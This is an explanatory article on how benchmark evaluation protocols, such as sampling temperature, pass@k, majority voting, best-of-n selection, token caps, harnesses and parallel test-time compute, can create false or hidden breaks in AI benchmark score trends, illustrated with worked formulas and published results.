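# How changes in evaluation protocol distort AI benchmark trends

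## What is an evaluation protocol, and what counts as a break in a score series?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Scores are usually percentages. Companies publish them when they release a model, and forecasters plot them against time to judge how fast AI is improving.

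The percentage also depends on how evaluators ran the test. The evaluation protocol is everything about how they run and score a model on a benchmark, apart from the model itself and the questions. It includes how they word the request, how many answers they collect, how they choose among them, how much text the model may produce and which tools it may use. Protocols have changed repeatedly since 2021, often with no mark on the chart, so a line of published scores can jump without a sudden change in the models, or stay smooth despite one.

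### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives answer B a probability of 70% and answer C 30%, sampling at temperature 1 keeps those odds, while at temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 84 to 16. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

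At any temperature above zero, a model's benchmark score can vary from run to run. In the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert puts the standard deviation between repeat runs at 0.25 to 1.5 percentage points for most recent benchmarks, and treats a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. Evaluators often average several runs to estimate pass@1, the expected share of problems a model solves with one sampled answer per problem. Under other protocols, they score the most common of several answers, or count a problem as solved if any of the answers is correct.

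Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Evaluators once had to prompt for it, with worked examples or just the words "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models do it without such prompts because their developers have trained them to produce a long chain of thought before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) briefly describes this training.

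The extra tokens add time and expense, so developers supply controls. OpenAI's current documentation lists effort levels from "none" to "max" and says a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on one problem. An evaluator can also set a token budget, a limit on the text a model may read and write on a task. A model that reaches an output limit while still reasoning may return no visible answer, which a grader will normally mark as wrong. Some older controls are gone. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on.

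Many newer benchmarks consist of tasks, such as repairing a bug or playing a game. A model needs a scaffold (also called a harness) for these tasks, which is the software that gives it prompts, tools and repeated turns. The research group Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

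### The four inputs to a score

A score S can be written as a function:

S = f(model, protocol, questions, grader)

The grader is the answer key, test program or second model that marks the output. Strictly, it is part of the protocol, but the formula lists it separately because someone can correct an answer key without running the model again. The essay *Understanding AI Benchmarks* uses a similar formula with different terms: model, settings, harness and scoring. The formula also needs a term for the questions, because a benchmark's name does not always determine which ones were used. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, which Epoch AI attributes to infrastructure trouble.

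Even on GPQA Diamond, evaluation settings vary. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run the benchmark and found different prompt wordings, system messages and default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). When it tried various prompts and temperatures on one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could be due to chance because the benchmark has only 198 questions. These choices may therefore not matter much for a modern reasoning model on a plain question-and-answer test.

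They mattered a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives the model's score as 99.9% in its opening. That sentence identifies the model, which is one of the four inputs. A footnote adds that OpenAI used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and a general note says that each score is the highest at any effort level.

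*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the remaining details. The model scored 99.9% on the "Semi-Private" set of games at the "high" effort level. The harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, the same model's best score on the same set was 62.7%. The grader compares the model's actions with a human baseline, so 99.9% is not simply the share of games that the model finished.

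Both scores are valid. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the other harness a measure of what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. It now publishes both scores, with labels. But someone who read only the opening of the announcement would not have known about the second score, which was 37 points lower.

### Breaks, real and false

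A score series is the scores on one benchmark in date order. It has a break when its level jumps or its slope changes. After a jump alone, the series keeps rising at its old rate from a new level, while a change in slope makes the yearly gain larger or smaller.

OpenAI's results table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, a rise of 92.1 points. The 7.8% came from the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI had already measured the effect of these settings. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% once they retained its reasoning and summarised old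 history instead of deleting it.

Some arithmetic separates the two causes. Let an old model m₁ have a score under an old protocol p₁, and a new model m₂ a score under a new protocol p₂, with the questions and grader unchanged. Then

S₂ − S₁ = [f(m₂, p₁) − f(m₁, p₁)] + [f(m₂, p₂) − f(m₂, p₁)]

The first bracket is the new model's gain under the old protocol. The second is the protocol effect, the difference between the same model's scores on the same questions under two protocols. If July's official harness and September's Standard harness are the same, as they appear to be, the figures are 92.1 = 54.9 + 37.2. Astra would have produced a large break on any chart, but about 40% of this one comes from the change in harness.

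That split uses Astra's scores to measure the effect of changing the harness. Using Sol's scores would give different figures, because the two settings raised Sol's score by 25 points on the public games. The effect on Astra also varies with effort level. In ARC Prize's results, the gap between the two harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort.

A false break is a jump or change of slope in a score series caused by the protocol rather than the models. When a jump is false, the first bracket in the equation contains only the usual progress, and the second contains the jump. A change of slope can also be false. If evaluators allow somewhat more tokens every year, the series steepens, but no single date marks the change.

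A hidden break is a real jump or change of slope in model capability that the published series does not show. It can arise when a better model arrives just as evaluators move to a stricter protocol, so that their effects on the score cancel. A protocol can also hide a break by holding every score down. Under the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and a chart of those two points would suggest that both models could barely play. To measure how much better Sol was, evaluators would need to score GPT-5.5 with the two settings on.

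Other events can change the trend in a score series even when evaluators run the models the same way. Maintainers may revise the questions but keep the benchmark's name, adding at most a version label, such as the "v2" that OpenAI prints after FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They may also correct the grader. Lambert cites a question that needs such a correction from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. It asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth, and the official answer is a synthetic element that is probably a solid. A developer may, knowingly or not, train a model on the test questions, which raises its score through memorization. A series also flattens as it nears 100%, or a somewhat lower ceiling if the answer key has errors, because few questions remain that a better model could newly get right.

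Several of these can happen at once, and they can happen after publication. OpenAI warns in its system card for Astra that graders, datasets and other measurement details change over time, so scores in older cards are generally not comparable with new ones. On September 22, 2026, nineteen days after the card came out, OpenAI revised Astra's figures on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

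### When the extra computation is part of the product

The equation treats model and protocol as separate inputs, but test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, is not always clearly part of one or the other. An evaluator who collects eight answers and submits the best has made a choice about measurement, but if a company sells a system that makes eight attempts before giving the customer a single reply, those attempts are part of the product. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* likewise counts parallel agents reaching a consensus inside the harness as one run, and distinguishes this from picking the best of several runs afterwards.

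xAI's Grok 4 models had four scores on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam at launch, each under different test conditions. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% as Grok 4 Heavy, which uses several agents on each problem. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports 50.7% on the text-only subset of the questions, so the last increase came with a change of questions.

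Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI* quotes Musk describing how the agents work independently and then compare their work, and how often only one of them finds the solution. The text of xAI's announcement mentions "parallel test-time compute" but doesn't give the number of agents. A chart in the announcement plots the extra test-time compute on an axis labeled "Pass@1 Accuracy". The label is defensible because the system returns one reply, but it could lead readers to think that the model made only one attempt.

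OpenAI has disclosed that some of its pro models use parallel test-time compute, but not how many attempts they make. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described GPT-5 pro as a version "with extended reasoning", which sounds like one longer chain of thought. Only OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* identifies it as the ordinary thinking model with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI's developer page *o3-pro* mentions only "more compute to think harder". OpenAI again confirmed that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model run with the parallel setting. Its current documentation for pro mode explains that the system aggregates the model's work into a final answer and bills for all the tokens, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Google is about as specific. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits that mode's 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam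 to parallel reasoning over several hypotheses.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, disclosed much more. The notes to its K2 Thinking announcement list the temperature, the token budgets and the number of runs behind each average. They also specify that Heavy Mode runs eight attempts at once and then has the model combine them. This raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 44.9% to 51.0%, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. The same notes report that the model scored 51.3% without a block on Hugging Face, a website where copies of the test questions may be available. On a chart, a higher score from eight attempts would look the same as one from possible access to leaked answers. The comparisons are still uneven, because Moonshot used the official GPT-5 Pro result as GPT-5's "heavy" score, and the number of attempts behind that result is unknown.

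Whether a gain of this kind is a false break depends on what the series is meant to track. If it tracks the best system a customer could buy on a given date, Grok 4 Heavy's six-point gain over Grok 4 with tools is real, because Heavy was a new product. If it tracks how much training has improved the models, the gain is a protocol effect, because both systems use much the same model. Both series are legitimate, but a trend line becomes misleading when it switches from one to the other, for instance by using a company's ordinary model for last year's score and its heavy version for this year's.

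Labels do not always show when a score series has switched from one agent to several. xAI's documentation for a later multi-agent Grok describes a choice of 4 or 16 agents per request, which developers make in some interfaces through the "reasoning effort" setting. OpenAI uses a setting with the same name to control how much reasoning the model does, and a separate setting to turn on pro mode. A score labeled "high effort" can therefore come from 16 agents or from one long chain of thought.

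The boundary is also moving into the models themselves. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among parallel subagents, and developers can use the prompt to adjust how much it delegates. Defaults also change between models. GPT-5.6 carries its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation into the next one by default, whereas OpenAI's earlier models did so only when told to. An evaluator whose code passes earlier responses along can therefore change the protocol just by changing the model name.

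## How can one model score differently under greedy decoding, majority voting, pass@k and best-of-n?

A model's score on the same questions and prompt can depend on how many answers the evaluator collects for each question and how the evaluator turns them into one score. Most published scores use one of four rules. Greedy decoding takes a single answer, with no random sampling. Majority voting samples k answers and submits the most common one. Papers label the result maj@k or cons@k and often call the method self-consistency. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Best-of-n uses a scoring model or a test program to rank n sampled answers and submits the top-ranked one.

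The choice of rule can move a score by tens of points. Most of the differences follow from a little probability.

### The formulas

Let pᵢ be the chance that one sampled answer to problem i is correct, at a given prompt and temperature, and let the benchmark have N problems. If the model answers each problem once, its expected score is the average of these chances:

pass@1 = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

For pass@k, suppose the k samples are independent. They all fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so

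pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, however small. Those chances can vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems graded by running tests. It shows three problems that a single Codex answer solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 respectively. With 100 samples, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once and has a 39% chance of solving the third.

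Voting depends on one more quantity. Let qᵢ be the chance of the most common wrong answer to problem i. As votes accumulate, each answer's share of them settles near its probability, so the correct answer wins if pᵢ is larger than qᵢ and loses if it is smaller:

maj@k → share of problems with pᵢ > qᵢ, as k grows

With enough samples, majority voting almost always selects the answer the model gives most often. This can raise the chance of a correct answer from 10% to nearly 100% if each wrong answer appears in less than 10% of samples. But if one wrong answer appears in 50% of samples, voting can reduce a 45% chance of being correct to almost zero.

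### Ten problems, three scores

The table applies these formulas to a benchmark of ten problems. Each of the last three columns gives the expected number of problems solved.

| Problems | pᵢ | Wrong answers | One sample | Many votes | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | any pattern | 3.6 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | scattered | 1.2 | 3 | 2.98 |
| 2 | 0.2 | one wrong answer half the time | 0.4 | 0 | 1.79 |
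| 1 | 0 | any pattern | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 52% | 70% | 88% |

The same model scores 52%, 70% or 88% depending on the evaluation protocol. Majority voting raises the score from 52% to 70%. It adds 0.1 to the score on each of the four easy problems and 0.6 on each of the three where the model's errors are scattered, but it subtracts 0.2 on each of the two where one wrong answer is common. The net gain is 1.8 problems, or 18 percentage points.

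More votes can lower the score. With ten votes per problem, the score is about 71% if the scattered wrong answers are all different, because majority voting still gets the two problems with a popular wrong answer right about 12% of the time. As votes are added, that percentage shrinks and the score falls toward its limit of 70%.

On hard tests, majority voting often lowers the chance of a correct answer on individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond and found that it did so on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. The overall score doesn't necessarily fall, because larger gains on other questions can offset these losses. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, voting can lower that rate by at most 20 points. If it is right 40% of the time and the correct answer is its most common one, voting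 can raise the rate by up to 60 points.

Converting one published score into another requires results for individual problems, which press releases seldom include. Putting the average into the formula for pass@k treats every problem as equally hard. For the ten problems, that gives 1 − 0.48¹⁰, or 99.9%, which overestimates the true figure of 88% because the model rarely or never solves a few of them.

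### Why greedy accuracy is a separate number

The table has no column for greedy decoding because the pᵢ do not determine the greedy score. Each pᵢ is the total probability of all outputs that end in the right answer, while greedy decoding produces only one output. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Greedy decoding always takes the first. If the first always leads to a wrong answer and the other two always lead to the right one, sampling succeeds 60% of the time and greedy decoding never does. If only the first leads to the right answer, and always does, sampling succeeds 40% of the time and greedy decoding always succeeds. On the ten problems above, a greedy score could in principle fall anywhere from 0% to 90%.

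On real benchmarks, greedy decoding has scored both above and below sampling. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) tested Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 26.5% with greedy decoding and 21.8% with one sample at temperature 0.6. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) also found that greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the benchmarks it covered. The main exception was AlpacaEval, which scores open-ended replies by how often they win a comparison.

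The usual advice for reasoning models is to avoid greedy decoding. Lambert notes that these models need a temperature above zero for their best scores, and quotes the warning "DO NOT use greedy decoding" from the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models. When evaluators replaced greedy decoding with averaged samples, the switch probably lowered older models' scores by a few points and raised those of newer models, so no single correction works for a series of scores that spans the change.

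### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

Evaluators do not know pᵢ and have to estimate pass@k from the answers they collect. They could draw exactly k answers per problem and check whether any is correct, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over problems. For values of k up to 100, they used n = 200.

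Suppose a model gives five answers to a problem, one of them correct, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@2. Six of the ten pairs of answers contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The formula tends to underestimate pass@2 because squaring 0.8 allows the same wrong answer to be drawn twice.

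We can calculate the bias exactly in a smaller case. Suppose the true chance of a correct answer is 0.5 and both n and k are 2, so the true pass@2 is 75%. The evaluator sees zero, one or two correct answers with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The estimator of Chen and colleagues returns 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, which average to 75%. The shortcut returns 0, 0.75 and 1, which average to 62.5%. Their estimator is unbiased for any n because any k of n independent answers are also k independent answers.

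Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut's error persists when n is more than five times k. The error shrinks as n grows, so an evaluator who uses the shortcut and collects more samples each year would report a rising pass@k for an unchanged model.

An unbiased estimate of voting accuracy works in the same way, by averaging the result of the vote over every possible group of k answers, but it requires a record of which answers agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored answers, of which eight are correct. A vote among nine of the 20 picks the right answer 20.5% of the time if all twelve wrong answers agree, and 97.8% of the time if they are all different. An archive that recorded only whether each answer was right is therefore enough to estimate pass@1 and pass@k, but it may leave the voting score almost completely undetermined.

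### How pass@k changes with temperature and training

The chances pᵢ depend on the model's sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes the answers more varied, which tends to make the model fail some problems it usually gets right and occasionally solve problems it usually gets wrong. The first effect matters most for pass@1 and the second for pass@k at large k. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

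*Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. At the lowest temperature, its pass@1 and pass@5 on HumanEval were both 45.7%, as one would expect if all five answers were the same. At a higher temperature, pass@1 fell to 40.2% while pass@5 rose to 59.6%. At the highest, they fell to 4.3% and 13.7%. An evaluator who reports several values of k from one batch of answers has to use the same temperature for all of them, which will usually lower one of the scores.

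Pass@k can also make a weak model look like a much stronger one. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.2% on pass@1 and 81.9% on pass@256 on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 85.0% on pass@1. A chart that compared the smaller model's pass@256 with DeepSeek-R1's pass@1 would show a gap of 3.1 percentage points, instead of the 56.8-point gap when both are scored on pass@1.

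The scoring rule can even determine whether a new model counts as progress. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) compared DeepScaleR with the small DeepSeek model it was built from through further reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR was ahead by 9.0 points on pass@1, 0.6 on pass@5 and 0.2 on pass@10. This may be because training made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. By contrast, s1.1-7B, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, beat its own starting model by 5.7 points on pass@1 and 13.5 on pass@10. The test has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two pass@10 gains is much larger than that.

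On multiple-choice tests, pass@k is close to meaningless at large k, because random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 16 attempts.

### Best-of-n depends on who chooses

A best-of-n score cannot exceed pass@n, because the selector has to submit one of the n answers it receives and fails whenever they are all wrong. The score is

best-of-n = pass@n × s

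where s is the share of cases in which the selector picks a correct answer, out of those in which at least one is available. With ten samples on the ten-problem benchmark, a selector with s = 0.9 scores 79%. One with s = 0.6 scores 53%, about the same as picking at random. A selector that favours wrong answers would do worse than a single sample.

Codex's scores varied widely with how its answers were selected. Chen and colleagues report that Codex-S, a version with additional training on self-contained functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. Generating 100 samples and submitting the one with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of how probable the text is under the model, raised this to 44.5%. Selecting with the unit tests raised it to 77.5%, but the same tests mark the problem, so this figure is pass@100. For the ordinary Codex model, ranking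 by total log-probability, which penalises long programs, could do slightly worse than picking at random.

Some selectors work well without access to the marking scheme. Chen and colleagues also used APPS, a larger set of programming problems whose statements include three example tests. They sampled 1,000 answers to each problem and kept only those that passed the example tests. On the introductory problems, an answer drawn from those that passed was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for an ordinary single sample and 25.0% for pass@1000. A human contestant can run the same three tests, so 22.8% is a fair measure of what the system could submit, though it takes 1,000 times as many samples.

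Mathematics problems rarely come with such tests, and selectors have done less well on them. For Minerva 62B on MATH, choosing the answer with the highest likelihood gave 23.8%, two points above a single random sample, while voting gave 42.0%. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on shows the same pattern. In *Believe Your Model* (2026), it scored 62.6% on AIME 2025 with pass@1, 64.8% with best-of-n and 77.2% with majority voting.

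A larger n can also make an imperfect selector worse. When a reward model, trained to score answers, makes the selection, each extra sample may be a wrong answer that it overrates. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that, for a reward model with a given average error, the loss in the worst case grows with the square root of n, up to a maximum. They also proved that voting can fail however many answers it uses, because a wrong answer may be more common than the right one. A "best-of-64" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which selector was used.

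### Minerva's paired scores

Minerva is a useful historical example because Lewkowycz and colleagues published its scores with and without voting for three model sizes on four benchmarks. The benchmarks were MATH, OCWCourses (272 undergraduate science problems from MIT), GSM8k (school word problems) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice questions on science and mathematics). Each cell gives the score from one answer, then the score from voting.

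| Model | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8k | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.1 → 25.4% | 7.7 → 12.5% | 16.2 → 28.4% | 35.6 → 43.4% |
| 62B | 27.6 → 43.4% | 12.9 → 23.5% | 52.4 → 68.5% | 53.9 → 63.5% |
| 540B | 33.6 → 50.3% | 17.6 → 30.8% | 58.8 → 78.5% | 63.9 → 75.0% |
| Votes (k) | 256; 64 for 540B | 64 | 100; 40 for 540B | 16 |

Majority voting raised scores by 4.8 to 19.7 points. On all four benchmarks, the 62B model with voting beat or nearly matched the 540B model without it. On MATH, it scored 43.4%, against 33.6% for the larger model.

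These pairs measure slightly different changes. On the first three benchmarks, the single answer was greedy and the votes came from samples at temperature 0.6. One sample at that temperature did worse than greedy decoding on MATH, so voting made up that loss and then added the gain over greedy decoding. On MMLU-STEM the prompt changed too. For the single score, the evaluators took the answer option the model scored highest, while for voting they had the model write out its reasoning first. Part of the 8-to-11-point gain there may come from the reasoning.

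The gain in points also varied with the model's starting score, so you can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a fixed number of points. However, the three MATH gains are nearly equal when measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the score as a fraction.

Majority voting reached 97% of its large-k accuracy by 64 votes on MATH and by 16 on GSM8k, so the smaller k for the 540B model probably lowered its score only slightly. Once there are enough votes to identify the model's most common answer, more votes rarely change the result. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate very roughly that telling two leading answers apart takes 4/(p₁ − p₂)² votes, where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. For a gap of 25 percentage points, that is 64 votes. Pass@k keeps rising for much longer, because each new sample may contain a rare success.

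For the 62B model on MATH, pass@256 was 84.5%, about twice the voting score, but part of the gap came from samples that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which the grader accepts because it checks only the final answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected problems on which the vote had failed and a single sample was correct. They estimated that 30% of those successes were false positives, and that the true pass@256 was above 68%. In many of the other failures, the correct answer was among the five most common, and counting any of those five raised the voting score from 43.4% to 64.9%.

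### Voting with reasoning models

Reasoning models start from higher values of pᵢ, but voting can still add a lot on difficult tests. Qwen3-8B's voting score of 77.2% on AIME 2025 is 14.6 points above its pass@1, a gain similar to Minerva's on MATH. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that voting among 512 samples on the same contest gave about 97% for gpt-oss-120b and 95% for gpt-oss-20b, both open models from OpenAI. With scores this close to 100%, voting narrows the gap between the larger and smaller model to about two points.

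Majority voting usually gains little from samples beyond the first few dozen. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) found that voting quickly stopped improving much on AIME 2025 and GPQA for Qwen3 and DeepSeek models.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much a perfect selector could improve on majority voting. They gave 150 recent contest questions to three open reasoning models and sampled 16 answers to each. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector would therefore have gained about nine points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, and fixing the other errors would have required generating new answers.

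Reasoning also changes how errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. For both models on all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%. In the notation above, reasoning tends to raise qᵢ relative to the other wrong answers, which should make voting less effective on the problems that remain hard.

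The scores support this only until they are adjusted for how much room each group had to improve. Across eight model configurations, a vote among eight samples added 1.1 points on MATH-500 for those with reasoning and 3.5 for those without. But the reasoning models started closer to 100%, and each group gained about a quarter of the remaining distance. On the other four benchmarks taken together, reasoning models gained 16% of that distance and the others 9%. Althoubi attributes this to reasoning also leaving far fewer problems on which most of the samples are wrong, which offsets the clustering of errors. Small gains from voting on an easy test are therefore weak evidence that changing the scoring rule would make little difference on a harder one.

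### Averaging runs and reporting the best one

Suppose an evaluator runs the whole benchmark several times, with one sample per problem each time, and averages the scores. This is still pass@1. If the samples are independent, the variance of one run's score is

(1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and averaging R runs divides it by R. Going from 5 runs to 25 cuts the standard deviation by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and leaves the expected score where it was. Reporting the best run is different, because the expected maximum rises with every additional attempt. For the ten-problem benchmark, the figures are as follows.

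| Runs | Expected average | Standard deviation of the average | Expected best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 11.8 points | 52% |
| 5 | 52% | 5.3 points | 65% |
| 25 | 52% | 2.4 points | 75% |

The best of the 25 runs scores 75%, below the pass@25 score of 90%, because pass@25 takes the best answer to each problem separately. But 75% is 23 points above the model's real single-sample accuracy, and a reader who saw only "75%, one answer per question" couldn't tell that the score came from the best of 25 runs.

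A ten-problem test exaggerates the noise, but some widely used tests are not much longer. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during sampling. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but 15 is too high for a standard deviation here. Even if a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, independent sampling on 30 questions would give a standard deviation of only 9.1 points. The 15 is more plausibly the spread between high and low runs. In their results over ten seeds, standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 0 to 8.9 points, which supports this reading.

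For the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Hochlehnert and colleagues report a mean of 28.7% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs would average about 34%, and the best of 25 about 38%, slightly above the 37.0% that DeepScaleR, a better model, averaged over ten runs. Selective reporting could therefore look like a real advance in training. Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points over the same DeepSeek model on several tests, but the repeated runs showed no statistically significant improvement.

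They recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. DeepSeek averaged 64 runs for its small models, the DeepScaleR team used 16, and the developers of the LIMO model used one. These differences make some points on a chart much less certain than others, but they do not bias the series upward or downward.

Lambert's measurements on the Olmo 3 models, from the research institute Ai2, show how much averaging reduces variation between scores. The standard deviation between repeat evaluations was 1.48 points on GPQA but only 0.54 on AIME 2024, where each score was an average of 32 runs. Because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of runs, single-run AIME scores would have had a standard deviation of about three points.

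Averaging over seeds does not remove every source of variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same evaluation on five computing clusters with different hardware, averaging over several seeds, and AIME 2024 scores still differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Even if a thousand runs measured a model's performance on those 30 questions almost exactly, an evaluator would still have only 30 questions from which to judge how it would do on others.

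## How much do token budgets, repeated submissions and scaffolds change a score?

Evaluators can use more computation on a problem by collecting more answers. They can also let a single attempt run longer, accept several submissions from it, or give the model better software to work with. These choices change a score by less than a point on some benchmarks and by 10 to 25 points on others.

### How limits restrict a run

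A run is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the final result. The reasoning-effort setting is the loosest control on a run, since it makes a model reason more or less without fixing an amount. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers in an organization, raising the setting multiplied the reasoning tokens in a run by up to 56.9 and the number of turns by up to 3.8. The cost of a run with Anthropic's Fable 5.2 rose from $1.05 to $7.54. The setting's labels, such as "high", also lack a common scale. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's models at "high" effort with 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software they used. They note that OpenAI does not disclose the numbers behind its own levels.

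A cap on output can cut an answer off mid-sentence. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) of Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8k test questions with greedy decoding, and changed only the cap.

| Cap (tokens) | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
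| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

An evaluator is unlikely to choose an eight-token cap for word problems, but can inherit one from default settings because very short caps made sense for benchmarks with one-letter answers. Caps in the middle of the table are a more realistic danger because the scores look plausible. At 256 tokens, the model finished only 40.8% of its answers but got 51.55% of the questions right, so at least a tenth of its answers must have contained the correct number before the cap cut them off. An evaluator can use the share of cut-off answers to detect a problem, but not to work out how many points to add back.

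Token caps affect reasoning models more. In a separate run with reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all its tokens on reasoning, never reached a final answer and scored 8.4%. Comparing this with the 51.55% in the table would wrongly suggest that reasoning makes the model much worse at school mathematics.

Evaluators do not always control the token limit. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and that some companies hosting the model allow fewer. Other hosts cut answers off below their advertised limits. One host never received the effort setting from an intermediary service, so the model scored the same at all three effort levels. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that another open model, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below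 40% through others. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this test, which explains part of the gap.

Agents can also face a limit on turns or time, which can lower their scores at higher effort settings. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how computer-using agents handle conflicts with other agents, allowed 20 steps per round. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort because it repeated the same reasoning and used up its steps. It reached the limit in 91.9% of the rounds it failed.

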